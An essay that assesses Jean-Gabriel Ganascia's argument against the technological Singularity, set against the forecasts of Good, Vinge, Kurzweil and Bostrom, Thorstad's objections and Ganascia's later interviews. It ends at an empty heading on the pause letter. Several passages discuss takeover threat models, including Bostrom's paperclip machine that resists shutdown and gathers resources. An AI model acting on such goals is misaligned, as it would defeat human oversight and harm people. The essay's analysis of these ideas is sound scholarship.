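# Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's case against the Singularity and how it has held up

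## The Singularity forecasts and Ganascia's position in 2017

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia is a French computer scientist and philosopher at Sorbonne University. Outside his field he is best known for *Le mythe de la Singularité* ("The Myth of the Singularity", 2017), subtitled "Should we fear artificial intelligence?" The Technological Singularity is a predicted moment when machines surpass human intelligence and improve themselves, causing a break in human history. Ganascia argued that forecasts of this moment are prophecy presented as science. The forecasts come mostly from a handful of authors writing in English between 1965 and 2014, and they do not all rely on the same argument.

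### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the central idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later writers often omit that condition when they quote him. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He also expected it to use vast artificial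 neural circuitry, a guess that has proved more accurate than his date.

The idea got its name later, when Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, used "singularity" in this sense in 1983. He popularized the term ten years later with a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) opens with the claim that "within thirty years", or by 2023, people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge then admitted that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. To keep his own forecast from moving forward each year, he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Of the two deadlines, 2030 is the fairer one to hold him to.

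Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might arise in several ways. A computer or a large network might "wake up", people might become so closely joined to their computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. The first three depend on hardware, and he based his date largely on how steadily hardware had improved. If the Singularity failed to happen, he wrote, chip designers would be unable to automate their increasingly complex work, performance would level off in the early 2000s, and computers would become very powerful without ever waking up.

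The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity more loosely, as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected people to merge with their machines, whereas Vinge feared that people might not survive them. His evidence consists of curves, which he uses to argue that technology improves exponentially, as biological evolution did before it. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every decade, and calculated that the twenty-first century would therefore contain about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

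Kurzweil gave separate dates for two events. The first is a computer passing the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. In the book, he expected this by the end of the 2020s. Galeon and Reedy (2017), in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, quote him in March 2017 giving 2029 for a valid Turing test and human-level intelligence, and 2045 for the Singularity, when he expects people to multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI.

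The factor of a billion comes from a calculation that the forecasting project AI Impacts reconstructed in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Kurzweil estimates that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. He expects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of $1,000 each, so each year's new machines will match the computing power of all human brains (10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶). By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ computations per second, and the same annual spending to yield a billion times the human total. Kurzweil places the Singularity in the mid-2040s rather than the early 2030s. AI Impacts could see no clear reason for this choice: if a year's output of machines equal to all human brains does not transform the world, it is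 hard to say why a billion times as much is the right threshold. The calculation covers only hardware. For software, Kurzweil relied on a separate hope that exponential improvement in brain scanning would let engineers copy the brain's methods by the mid-2020s.

### A feedback loop and a trend line

Good described a mechanism, whereas Kurzweil extrapolated a trend, so an objection can defeat one argument without affecting the other. If Moore's law stops, Kurzweil's calculation fails, but Good's argument still applies to the first machine that outdoes its designers, however and whenever people build it. Good mentioned a date only in passing, and his reasoning does not depend on it.

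The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished Kurzweil's accelerating change from Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's "event horizon", the thesis that nobody can predict what a mind smarter than their own will do, and complained about people who mash the three together. The three support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong ones. For example, a forecaster who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, assumes that those machines would not speed up chip design, whereas Good expected that they would.

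In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out Good's argument in three steps so that critics could say which one they rejected. The first is that there will be human-level AI. The second is that, if there is, AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow. The third is that, if that happens, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers qualified each step with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a loss of interest or deliberate prevention.

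Chalmers distinguished this from a "speed explosion". Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and human-level machines take over the designing. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Physical limits would stop the process before speed became infinite. Chalmers did not trust hardware trends to predict when human-level AI would arrive, because he thought software was the bottleneck. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if it arrived within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

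His last step is the most open to objection, since it needs each gain in intelligence to lead quickly to the next even as the remaining problems get harder. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad doubts that this would happen, because good ideas tend to become harder to find as a field matures. He uses Moore's law as an example. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, and the industry sustained Moore's law only by putting in enormously more labour and money. Good's loop may still be possible, but its proponents need to argue that it would be fast.

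### Bostrom's superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the discussion its most influential academic form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He uses the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all fields. His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, first published in 1998, explicitly left open whether such an intellect would be conscious and made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

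Bostrom is more careful about timing in the 2014 book. He gave no arrival date of his own and reported what experts thought. He and Vincent Müller had polled four groups of them in 2012 and 2013, asking when a machine would be able to do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary worker. *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, by AI Impacts, lists the median dates as 2022 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for a 50 percent chance and 2075 for a 90 percent chance. Only 31 percent of the people asked replied.

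The stage after that alarmed readers. Bostrom thought machines would probably move quickly from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. Thorstad cites one of Bostrom's growth models, in which a machine needs 7.5 months to become twice as intelligent. By 17.9 months it is a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and the curve shoots up to infinity at month 18. A system on that path might be beyond anyone's control before people understood what was happening. In the review *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015), an AI researcher who did not share Bostrom's outlook, summed up the policy that went with this view as heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps its restriction to a small set of government-approved researchers.

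### Weak AI, strong AI and the machines of 2017

Ganascia uses "weak AI" for today's machines, which simulate particular mental abilities. He uses "strong AI" for a machine that would have a mind, consciousness and aims of its own. The distinction goes back to the American philosopher John Searle, who introduced "strong AI" in 1980 as the name for a position he wanted to refute. Searle imagined an English speaker locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook for manipulating them. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to pass back correct answers without understanding any Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program, however good its answers, is not enough for understanding.

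Other writers use "strong" and "weak" AI to describe a difference in capability. In *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, an article that builds on Ganascia's book, Leroux and Larivée (2025) call AI strong if it could go on learning indefinitely without human help, and weak if it needs supervision and commands. The two usages can classify the same machine differently. Bostrom's superintelligence need not be conscious, and Chalmers stipulated that only behaviour matters for his argument, so a machine could be weak AI in Ganascia's sense and still do everything that worried Good and Bostrom. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) likewise means a machine that can do the whole range of human intellectual tasks, whether or not it is conscious.

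The machines being debated in 2017 were built with machine learning, a family of methods in which a program adjusts itself from data or experience instead of following only hand-written rules. In supervised learning, people supply examples labelled with the right answer, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and the program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. Unsupervised learning uses no labels, and the program looks for structure in the data, for instance by grouping a shop's customers by similar habits. In reinforcement learning, the program acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and changes its behaviour to earn more reward, as when it plays a game thousands of times and scores a point for each win.

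AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind that could only play Go, combined two of these. It learned first from the recorded moves of strong human players and then by playing against itself. Go has more than 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far too many to search, and many specialists had expected computers to need another decade to beat the best players. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016.

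Image recognition had moved just as fast. After a breakthrough in 2012 with neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple connected units, the best systems by 2015 made fewer mistakes than a trained human on a standard set of photographs. Language software lagged behind. The public had machine translation and voice assistants, and had seen Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to produce racist remarks within a day of its release in March 2016. Nobody outside a laboratory had used a large language model. In June 2017, some months after Ganascia's book came out, Google researchers published the design that underlies these models, and ChatGPT followed in late 2022.

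### The warnings and the French response

The public alarm about AI started before AlphaGo and the advances in image recognition. In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Both men signed an open letter on AI in January 2015, along with hundreds of researchers and entrepreneurs.

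In France, that letter irritated two members of parliament, the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot, enough that they attacked it in an official report. The parliamentary office that assesses science and technology published their report, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* ("For a controlled, useful and demystified artificial intelligence"), on 15 March 2017. De Ganay and Gillot (2017) dated AI's arrival in public debate to the letter, found it striking that no serious argument supported its warning of malevolent machines, and blamed it for feeding irrational fears. Their complaint is rather hard on the letter, which mainly asked for research into making AI reliable and beneficial, and it fits the newspaper coverage better.

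The two rapporteurs, De Ganay and Gillot, were less dismissive of the Singularity than their title. They described it as the passage from weak to strong AI and allowed that it might be a risk in the long term, but they also wrote of a "dystopian prophetism" that science could not demonstrate. They noted that machine learning was still largely supervised. The last four of their fifteen proposals concern demystification. They called for schools to teach computing with some AI in it, for campaigns and television programmes for adults, and for vigilance about spectacular and alarmist uses of the idea of AI.

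### Ganascia before the book

Ganascia trained in engineering and philosophy, and has worked in both ever since. His early research, in the 1980s, was on symbolic machine learning, in which a program uses examples to infer explicit rules that a person can read. Neural networks store what they learn as millions of numerical weights, which nobody can read in that way. He pursued his symbolic research at LIP6, the computer science laboratory of Pierre and Marie Curie University, which became part of Sorbonne University in 2018. He therefore came to the Singularity debate as a machine-learning researcher, but from a different tradition than the one that produced AlphaGo.

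He also works on computational ethics, writing moral rules in formal logic so that a program can reason about cases where they conflict. One of his examples is whether it is acceptable to lie to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. By 2014 he was deputy director of OBVIL, a research cluster in which his team and literary scholars studied texts with computers. In September 2016 he became chair of COMETS, the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation. The legal scholar Christine Noiville succeeded him in 2021.

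Ganascia had already expressed some of the book's outlook in *De l’intelligence artificielle aux humanités numériques*, an interview that Stephan-Eloise Gras published in June 2014. He told Gras that the founders of AI in 1955 and 1956 wanted to study intelligence rather than rebuild it. They planned to divide it into separate aspects and get a machine to reproduce each one, but in his account the public soon mistook this for a project to build a complete artificial mind. He also objected to Kurzweil presenting himself as the heir of John von Neumann, the mathematician who spoke in the 1950s of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. According to Ganascia, von Neumann meant something else, since exponential growth in what technology can do does not imply that technology can overtake people. On this point, Vinge had taken much the same view. He thought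 von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind and that the superhuman intellect was a later addition.

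## What Le mythe de la Singularité argued

Ganascia made his case in a 135-page essay for general readers. *Intelligence artificielle* (Henne, 2017), a review in *Le Monde*'s book supplement, sets out much of it in Ganascia's own phrases, and he restated parts of it in an article that November and in an interview about the book. French reviewers liked the essay. The neuroscientist Yehezkel Ben-Ari, in *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers* on Le blog de Ben Ari, welcomed it as a cold shower for pseudo-scientists. La Vie des idées (2018) counted it among the indignant or ironic correctives to transhumanism, the movement to enhance people through technology. None of these reviewers argued against it, so the best replies have to come from other sources, often the writers Ganascia was attacking.

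### Prophecy or prediction

Ganascia argues that announcements of the Singularity lack the checkable evidence that a scientific prediction rests on, so they are at most a prophecy or a "vast cosmic narrative" that the public mistakes for science. Henne reports that Ganascia also objects on moral grounds, because the prophets present a single scenario as fated, and if nothing can change the outcome, nobody is responsible for it.

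Leroux and Larivée test the first charge with a criterion from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. They say believers in the Singularity allow for so many outcomes (uploaded minds, biotechnology, conscious robots) and dates that they can never be proved wrong.

This criticism is only half fair. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and he was wrong. Vinge's window ends in 2030, and Kurzweil tied his 2029 date to a particular test. These forecasts can fail, so they are predictions, even if the reasons for them are poor. The charge fits Kurzweil's later stages better, since it is unclear what measurement would show that people had multiplied their intelligence a billionfold. The complaint about fatalism also fits Kurzweil, but it does not fit Good, who thought the outcome depended on the machine being docile,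 or Bostrom, who wrote in the hope of changing the outcome.

Ganascia made some unsupported forecasts of his own. In La Réserve Magazine's *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?* he said he was convinced that "we will always maintain power over the decisions to be taken", but he gave no evidence that we always will.

### What rests on the doubling time

The empirical argument is about exponential curves. Moore's law is a regularity that engineers observed in their own industry. Such regularities can stop, so a date extrapolated from one is not guaranteed to be right.

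The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. Kurzweil's 2045 is 28 years after 2017. Doubling every two years gives 14 doublings, or a factor of about 16,000 (2¹⁴). Doubling every 18 months gives 18⅔ doublings and a factor of about 416,000, which is 25 times as much. Both doubling times are cited as Moore's law, and Leroux and Larivée give both in a single paragraph. If doubling slowed to every four years, the factor would be only 128.

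Kurzweil's forecast requires faster growth than any of these. He calculates that the computing power $1,000 buys will grow a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. That is about 30 doublings in 13 years, or one about every five months. At one doubling every two years, computing power would grow about 90-fold over the same period. Kurzweil answers that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, but that only makes his forecast depend more heavily on the trend.

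Industry leaders disagree even about whether Moore's law still holds. Leroux and Larivée describe how the head of the chip company Nvidia declared it dead in 2022, and the head of its rival Intel declared it alive a few days later. Both were launching new chips and had a commercial reason to say what they did.

Two further objections are weaker. Leroux and Larivée say forecasters contradict themselves when they rely on a smooth curve and then predict a sudden break in history. But a steady trend in one quantity can push another over a threshold, as steady heating eventually makes water boil. Le blog de Ben Ari criticizes Kurzweil's curve of evolution for leaving out the mass extinctions. Kurzweil could reply that evolution picked up again after each one.

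A more serious problem is that the curve may not measure intelligence. Thorstad considers the claim that machine intelligence has grown thirty-three-million-fold in fifty years, and asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for the claim to be both true and useful to the argument. Thirty-three million is about 2²⁵, the growth Moore's law gives over fifty years, so anyone who makes the claim has probably treated the number of transistors as a measure of intelligence.

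These points weaken the case for Kurzweil's date but not for Good's feedback loop. To answer Good, Ganascia needed a reason to think that machines would never become better than people at designing machines.

### What a learning machine gets from people

He looked for one in the way machines learn. Programs in 2017 depended on what people gave them, such as labelled examples or a score to maximise. If everything they produce is processed human knowledge, they cannot surpass the people who teach them. Leroux and Larivée, citing his book, give the example of a program that detects cancer on an X-ray. It uses medical knowledge that people transferred to it and generates none itself.

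In other statements from the period, he was more specific about what he thought machines could not do. He told La Réserve Magazine that they would not start imagining things or writing great novels, though they could simulate parts of the creative process. He had worked on a program that improvised jazz by combining musical elements according to rules, and he said even musicians found the results interesting. In June 2017 he presented the book at the law firm Dreyfus & associés. According to the firm, he held that some tasks would always need a person, such as moderating hate speech online, because a robot could not tell a serious remark from an ironic one.

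He was less consistent about whether machines produce knowledge. In a 2017 article for *L'entreprise à l'heure de l'intelligence artificielle*, a special issue from the French security studies institute INHESJ, he wrote that machine learning automatically constructs knowledge from huge masses of data, and that computers prove theorems or help to prove them. He also told La Réserve Magazine that AI uses data "to build new knowledge". These statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that machines generate no knowledge. Perhaps he meant that programs can find patterns nobody had noticed but do not understand or imagine anything.

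Ganascia left open whether machines could in principle be creative. He wrote in the INHESJ article that AI rests on the conjecture that people can describe every cognitive function, perhaps including scientific discovery and artistic creativity, precisely enough to reproduce it on a computer. He added that nothing had yet refuted or proved this conjecture. Leroux and Larivée make a much stronger claim of their own, that AI cannot produce anything outside the data people give it.

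An obvious objection is that a pupil can surpass a teacher, as AlphaGo did. Leroux and Larivée themselves report that its successors play chess, shogi and Atari games without prior instruction. Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament who wrote in the same INHESJ issue as Ganascia, thought AlphaGo had shown creativity. He asked whether AI would one day discover new scientific laws, and answered that its results gave researchers no cause for worry yet but this could change very quickly.

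People still supplied those programs with the game and the scoring rules. The argument that machines depend on people therefore applies better to their aims than to their skill.

### Autonomy without a will

Ganascia's main reason for thinking that machines are not dangerous concerns their aims. As Henne reports, he distinguishes technical autonomy, a machine's ability to reach a decision by itself, from philosophical autonomy, which it would have if it gave itself "the rules and the purposes of its behaviour". In the INHESJ article he calls the second kind moral autonomy, and he concludes that machines are in no way an existential risk to humanity. The argument has three premises:

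1. A machine could threaten humanity's existence only if it had aims of its own.
2. Today's machines have no will and remain tied to the objectives that people set.
3. Nothing in current research leads from technical to philosophical autonomy.

The last two premises were fairly safe to assume in 2017. Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, told INHESJ that whether machines would ever form intentions was still an abstract question for philosophers and futurologists. But Ganascia more or less assumes the first premise, which Bostrom rejects.

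Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense depends on performance and does not require a will. His best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has a reason to acquire materials and energy, because they would let it make more paperclips, and a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it would then make fewer. A sufficiently capable machine could ruin the world this way without hating anybody. It would still be tied to the objective that people had set, as the second premise requires.

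Ganascia partly concedes the point. In the INHESJ article, he wrote that machines sometimes baffle people and lead them astray in the course of an action. With ordinary software, people notice the fault and correct the instruction. If Bostrom is right about how fast machines would improve, people might not have time to do this, and the machine's lack of a will would not protect them.

### Thorstad's objection to the growth rates

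Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence, once near the human level, would grow as fast and for as long as the Singularity requires. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level.

The requirement is severe because most proponents imagine a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad calculates that at 2 percent growth a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Neither looks much like an explosion, so most models, including Bostrom's 18-month model, assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising and intelligence reaches infinity at a definite date.

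Rapid growth in the past is poor evidence that it will continue through several more orders of magnitude. The world's population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model in which it reached infinity by 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion, and the projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He also expects a slowdown because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish go first and the rest are harder to catch. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

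How much this matters depends on how quickly research gets harder compared with how quickly the researchers improve. Chalmers's speed explosion, which takes four years in all, assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of design work. If each doubling needed twice as much work as the last, the extra work would cancel out the extra speed, so every doubling would take two years and there would be no explosion.

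The semiconductor industry, Thorstad's own example, falls well short of that. Its research productivity fell eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling needed only about 14 percent more research than the one before. With that figure in Chalmers's series, the explosion takes about four years and eight months instead of four years. On this evidence, machines that did all the research and doubled in speed each time would speed up much faster than the research got harder.

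Thorstad's objection is stronger where progress depends on more than faster thinking. Chip designers also need factories, and drug researchers need trials, neither of which speeds up just because the researchers think faster. He argues that proponents of an intelligence explosion are predicting something extraordinary and have not produced the correspondingly strong evidence they need, though he does not say that such an explosion is physically impossible. This case for scepticism would hold even if Ganascia were wrong about the will.

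### Old stories

Ganascia's remaining arguments are about the people who tell the Singularity story. In the INHESJ article, he traces the idea of a machine that rivals people back to legends such as the Golem, a clay figure that comes to life in Jewish folklore. He says Hawking, Musk and Kurzweil have revived the idea, and he declines to discuss it further because it owes more to science fiction than to scientific reality. He told La Réserve Magazine that the creature turning against its creator was an ancestral myth and nothing to fear. In Le blog de Ben Ari, Ben-Ari credits Ganascia with the point that struck him most, how closely the Singularity's promises resemble the monotheistic belief in a better world to come.

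This fails as an argument that the forecasts are false. Alchemists dreamed of turning one element into another for reasons that had little to do with science, and physicists have since done it. Villani begins his own INHESJ article by calling the creation of a new intelligence one of humanity's oldest dreams, then treats that dream as one of the motives of a real science. Good had also anticipated the objection. *Ultraintelligent Machines* quotes him as finding it curious that people so seldom discussed the control of such machines outside science fiction, and adding that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

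The origin of an idea can still affect how much weight its popularity deserves. If people find the story of a rebellious creation gripping whatever the evidence, then widespread belief in it, even among famous physicists, is little evidence that it is true. Ganascia can fairly use the Golem to explain why a weak argument persuades so many people, but he first has to show that the argument is weak.

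### Arsonist firefighters

Ganascia's last argument is about the motives of the technology companies that warn about AI. He compares them to a firefighter who starts fires, since they raise the alarm about something they are building themselves. Henne reports that Ganascia calls this "bewitched charity" in his conclusion. By warning of the dangers, a company makes itself look benevolent. It also presents the technology as inevitable, so that the most anyone can do is let well-meaning companies steer it. According to Leroux and Larivée, the motives he suggests are human hubris, publicity and political gain.

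Ganascia thinks the companies' political gain matters most. According to Henne, he argues that they are gradually taking over the state's work in security, biometric identification and health, which they claim to do better and more cheaply. Henne also reports his argument that they are creating a society whose development only they can control. Talk of a distant machine takeover distracts people from this. He told La Réserve Magazine that democratic states have territories and strict rules, whereas digital powers don't have to account for their actions.

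Ganascia's suspicion about motives is hard to apply consistently. Good and Vinge gave their warnings long before these companies existed or had anything to gain, and Hawking had no AI to sell. The companies also didn't all take the same position. Facebook was one of those Ganascia accused, but LeCun, speaking as its head of AI research, publicly agreed with him. LeCun told INHESJ that no rational argument supported a scenario like that of *The Matrix*, a film in which machines enslave humanity.

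In "Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool" (2018), reprinted in the collection *AI and the Singularity*, the risk researcher Seth Baum warned that companies might also promote doubt about superintelligence to protect their profits and avoid regulation, as tobacco companies had done with the harm of smoking. If a company can profit from promoting either belief in superintelligence or doubt about it, its motives do not show which view is true.

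The point about power does not depend on companies' motives, since they could fully believe their own warnings and still take over work that belongs to elected governments. In Henne's account, Ganascia concludes that people should watch whoever decides what the machines are for. Bostrom could accept that advice, since somebody also had to give the machine its goal in his example.

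## What Ganascia has said since, 2018 to 2026

Ganascia has not changed his conclusion since the book, but he now concedes so much ability to machines that his case depends mostly on the claim that they have no will.

### Ahead "in most fields"

In the summer of 2018 he wrote the opening article of The UNESCO Courier's special issue on AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Much of it repeats his INHESJ article from the year before, including the Golem and the conclusion that machines without a will pose no existential threat. But he also wrote that computers could reconstruct most dimensions of intelligence, "except perhaps humour", and that machines were exceeding our cognitive faculties "in most fields". That assessment was generous for 2018. His examples included programs that beat champions at chess or Go and others that diagnosed melanomas from photographs better than dermatologists,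 but each could do only its own task.

He discussed three fears about AI. He said work was changing rather than disappearing. He thought people would keep their personal freedom as long as they stayed vigilant about intrusions into their private lives. The third fear was that more intelligent machines would replace humanity, which he ruled out unconditionally.

Ganascia cited the economist Herbert Simon as an example of the reckless forecasts of AI's early years. Simon declared in 1958 that a machine would be world chess champion within ten years, but in 1965 a ten-year-old child beat a computer at chess. Ganascia also reports that a program defeated the reigning champion in 1997. Simon's prediction therefore came true 29 years late, which is a stronger reason to distrust predicted dates than to doubt that machines will catch up.

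Ganascia repeated that no one had proved or disproved AI's founding conjecture, which is that people can describe every cognitive function precisely enough to program it. He now called the conjecture "both open and full of potential". That is hard to reconcile with his remark to La Réserve Magazine, at some point while he chaired COMETS, that machines would not start "writing great novels", because creation involves a sensitivity and soulfulness that physics cannot begin to grasp. If physics cannot grasp these qualities, a programmer presumably cannot describe them precisely either, so he was predicting that a conjecture he elsewhere called open would prove false.

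### Deception, data and proof

His next book on the subject, *Servitudes virtuelles* (Seuil, 2022), was about power and freedom. The publisher's announcement quotes him as saying that people are less constrained than they used to be but more and more deceived, and that in an information society deception works like counterfeit money. He also attacks the usual ethics of AI. He had spent five years chairing one of the committees that oversee it, and he thinks such committees mostly produce empty recommendations and sometimes echo outdated fears while missing plain risks, such as close tracking of individuals and techniques for capturing the brain's desires.

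A review on the philosopher Roger-Pol Droit's website, *Vivre parmi les machines intelligentes*, highlights two of the book's complaints. The first is that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg openly describe projects that would bypass individual choice, and nobody protests. The second is that unless Europe acts, the idea of sovereignty on which the rule of law depends will disappear under pressure from the large internet companies and authoritarian powers such as China and Russia. The companies' power was one theme among several in 2017 and is the main subject of this book.

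The same year he considered whether correlations in huge quantities of data can replace scientific models. The journalist Chris Anderson had announced "the end of theory" in 2008, arguing that science should follow the approach that had made Google successful in advertising. Ganascia (2022), in *Enjeux épistémologiques de la science des données*, replied that correlations are very useful for targeting advertisements, translating texts and suggesting hypotheses to scientists, but that they remain conjectures without a proof or a causal explanation.

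His example is sunscreen. People who apply it repeatedly get more skin cancer, but a program given only this correlation cannot determine whether the cream causes the cancer or its users spend more time in the sun. To find out, a researcher has to compare people with the same exposure, some who use the cream and some who do not. Collecting more of the same data does not help much because few people use sunscreen and stay indoors, so someone has to suspect that exposure matters and look for the missing cases.

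He also admitted that theory had fallen behind practice. In the 1990s machine learning had mathematical foundations, among them Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" learning, which gives the number of examples a program needs before anyone should trust the rule it has found. Suppose a program has 1,000 candidate rules, one of them exactly right, and picks any rule that fits all its examples. About 200 examples are enough to be 95 percent confident that the rule it picks will be wrong in no more than 5 percent of new cases. A neural network with a million 16-bit weights has so many possible settings that the same formula gives a requirement of over 220 million examples. Networks often work well with far fewer, and Ganascia wrote that nobody had yet clearly explained mathematically why they were so remarkably effective, though he added that such a theory might still come.

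This is more careful than his earlier statements that machine learning automatically constructs knowledge. By the standard of the 2022 article, machine learning constructs hypotheses, which become knowledge once they are tested or proved. The standard doesn't require a person to do the testing or proving, so a machine that supplied a proof along with its conjecture would meet it.

### What the language models changed

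By October 2024, when the marketing consultant Yann Gourvennec interviewed him, ChatGPT had been available for almost two years. The interview, Visionary Marketing's *AGI (General Artificial Intelligence), Myth or Reality?*, contains his clearest concession. People had thought of language as first and foremost a matter of grammar, syntax and vocabulary, he said, and were now realising that machines could reproduce linguistic abilities "with just a few probabilities". He found this really exciting. Coming from someone who had made his career in symbolic AI, it is a substantial admission. ("A few" is an understatement, since a language model uses billions of learned weights to calculate how probable each possible next word is.)

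Ganascia did not think the models could reason reliably. He said they repeat common knowledge and go completely wrong "as soon as you shift the situation a little". He enjoyed catching them out with logic puzzles, though he gave no examples. One such failure would be a model that is given the familiar riddle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, and recites the usual crossings even when told that the boat has room for everything. He thought such failures understandable in programs built to select words by probability. If that explanation is right, the failures should persist as the models improve, but a few puzzles tried in 2024 could not establish that.

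He also became more precise about what he was rejecting. In 2018 he had treated strong AI and AGI as two names for the same science fiction. Now he separated AGI from the Singularity, which he described as a break in human history, sometimes with people downloading their minds into machines. He had written a novel about such downloading under the name Gabriel Naëj. He said Vinge had predicted the Singularity for 2023 and "clearly, it's not here yet", but Vinge's forecast extended to 2030.

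By contrast, he defined AGI as the idea that machines will one day emulate all human cognitive functions. This is very close to the conjecture on which he says researchers founded AI in 1956. He could hardly call that conjecture open and AGI a myth without giving a further reason.

### Intelligence and its three kinds of consciousness

Gourvennec asked whether he was prepared to change his mind about AGI, given that Yann LeCun believed in it despite his hostility to generative AI. "Absolutely not!" Ganascia said, and blamed a misunderstanding about the word "intelligence". He said machines may well emulate each cognitive capacity better than people do, but they still would not be more intelligent than people, because they have no consciousness.

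By this refusal, Ganascia concedes nearly everything that Good and Bostrom needed. A machine that surpassed people in every cognitive capacity would be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, whether or not Ganascia agreed to call it intelligent.

He based another argument on the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences. Brain imaging shows that the areas active during a task differ from person to person, and he concluded that "intelligence cannot be general, since it varies for each individual". This does not follow, because people also differ in which languages they speak, yet one program can translate between dozens of them.

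Most of his case therefore depends on consciousness, and he distinguished three meanings of the word:

- Projection. People say that a robot vacuum cleaner went into a corner because it "knows" there is dust there. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls things that we describe in this way intentional systems, and Ganascia sees no harm in the habit.
- Reflection. People examine what they have done and ask whether it was right. He thinks machines can do something similar, since they can learn from past choices, and his own team works on programs that weigh the consequences of an action against moral rules before acting.
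- Emotion. A machine with feelings would want things for itself. He imagines asking a self-driving car to go to the beach, and the car refusing because of the sand and heading for a cinema with a very clean car park.

He considers emotion probably the most important of the three, and says that a machine with emotion would be a disaster but that fortunately none exists. When Gourvennec suggested that machines might already be sentient, he answered that it depended on the definition of sentience. He said much the same about a paper on machine consciousness that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio had co-written.

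The car illustrates Ganascia's fear well, but it does not need feelings to behave that way. If its manufacturer had programmed it to minimize its cleaning costs, it might avoid the beach just as persistently. The passenger's problem would then be a badly set objective, as in Bostrom's paperclip example. Ganascia also insisted that machines "must always be submitted to our will and control". That is sensible advice, and Bostrom would agree, but it would be unnecessary if machines could not escape human control.

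Ganascia illustrated the difference between intelligence and will with an example from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who built a mechanical calculator. Pascal wrote in the *Pensées* that his machine produced effects nearer to thought than anything animals do, but did nothing that would lead anyone to say it had a will, as animals do. Ganascia says the same is true of computers. The comparison is a good illustration of his point that performance can rise indefinitely without a will appearing. It is less helpful for judging danger, because Pascal's calculator did one sum at a time while somebody turned its wheels, and never had to plan how to reach a goal. A machine that does plan can cause trouble in the steps it takes.

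When Gourvennec suggested that a machine might reprogram itself, Ganascia replied briefly that this was "exactly the definition of machine learning" and nothing new, and that the real question was whether the machine had a will. But self-reprogramming is where Good's feedback loop of self-improvement starts, and a machine could design better machines without having a will.

### The pause letter and Sam Altman

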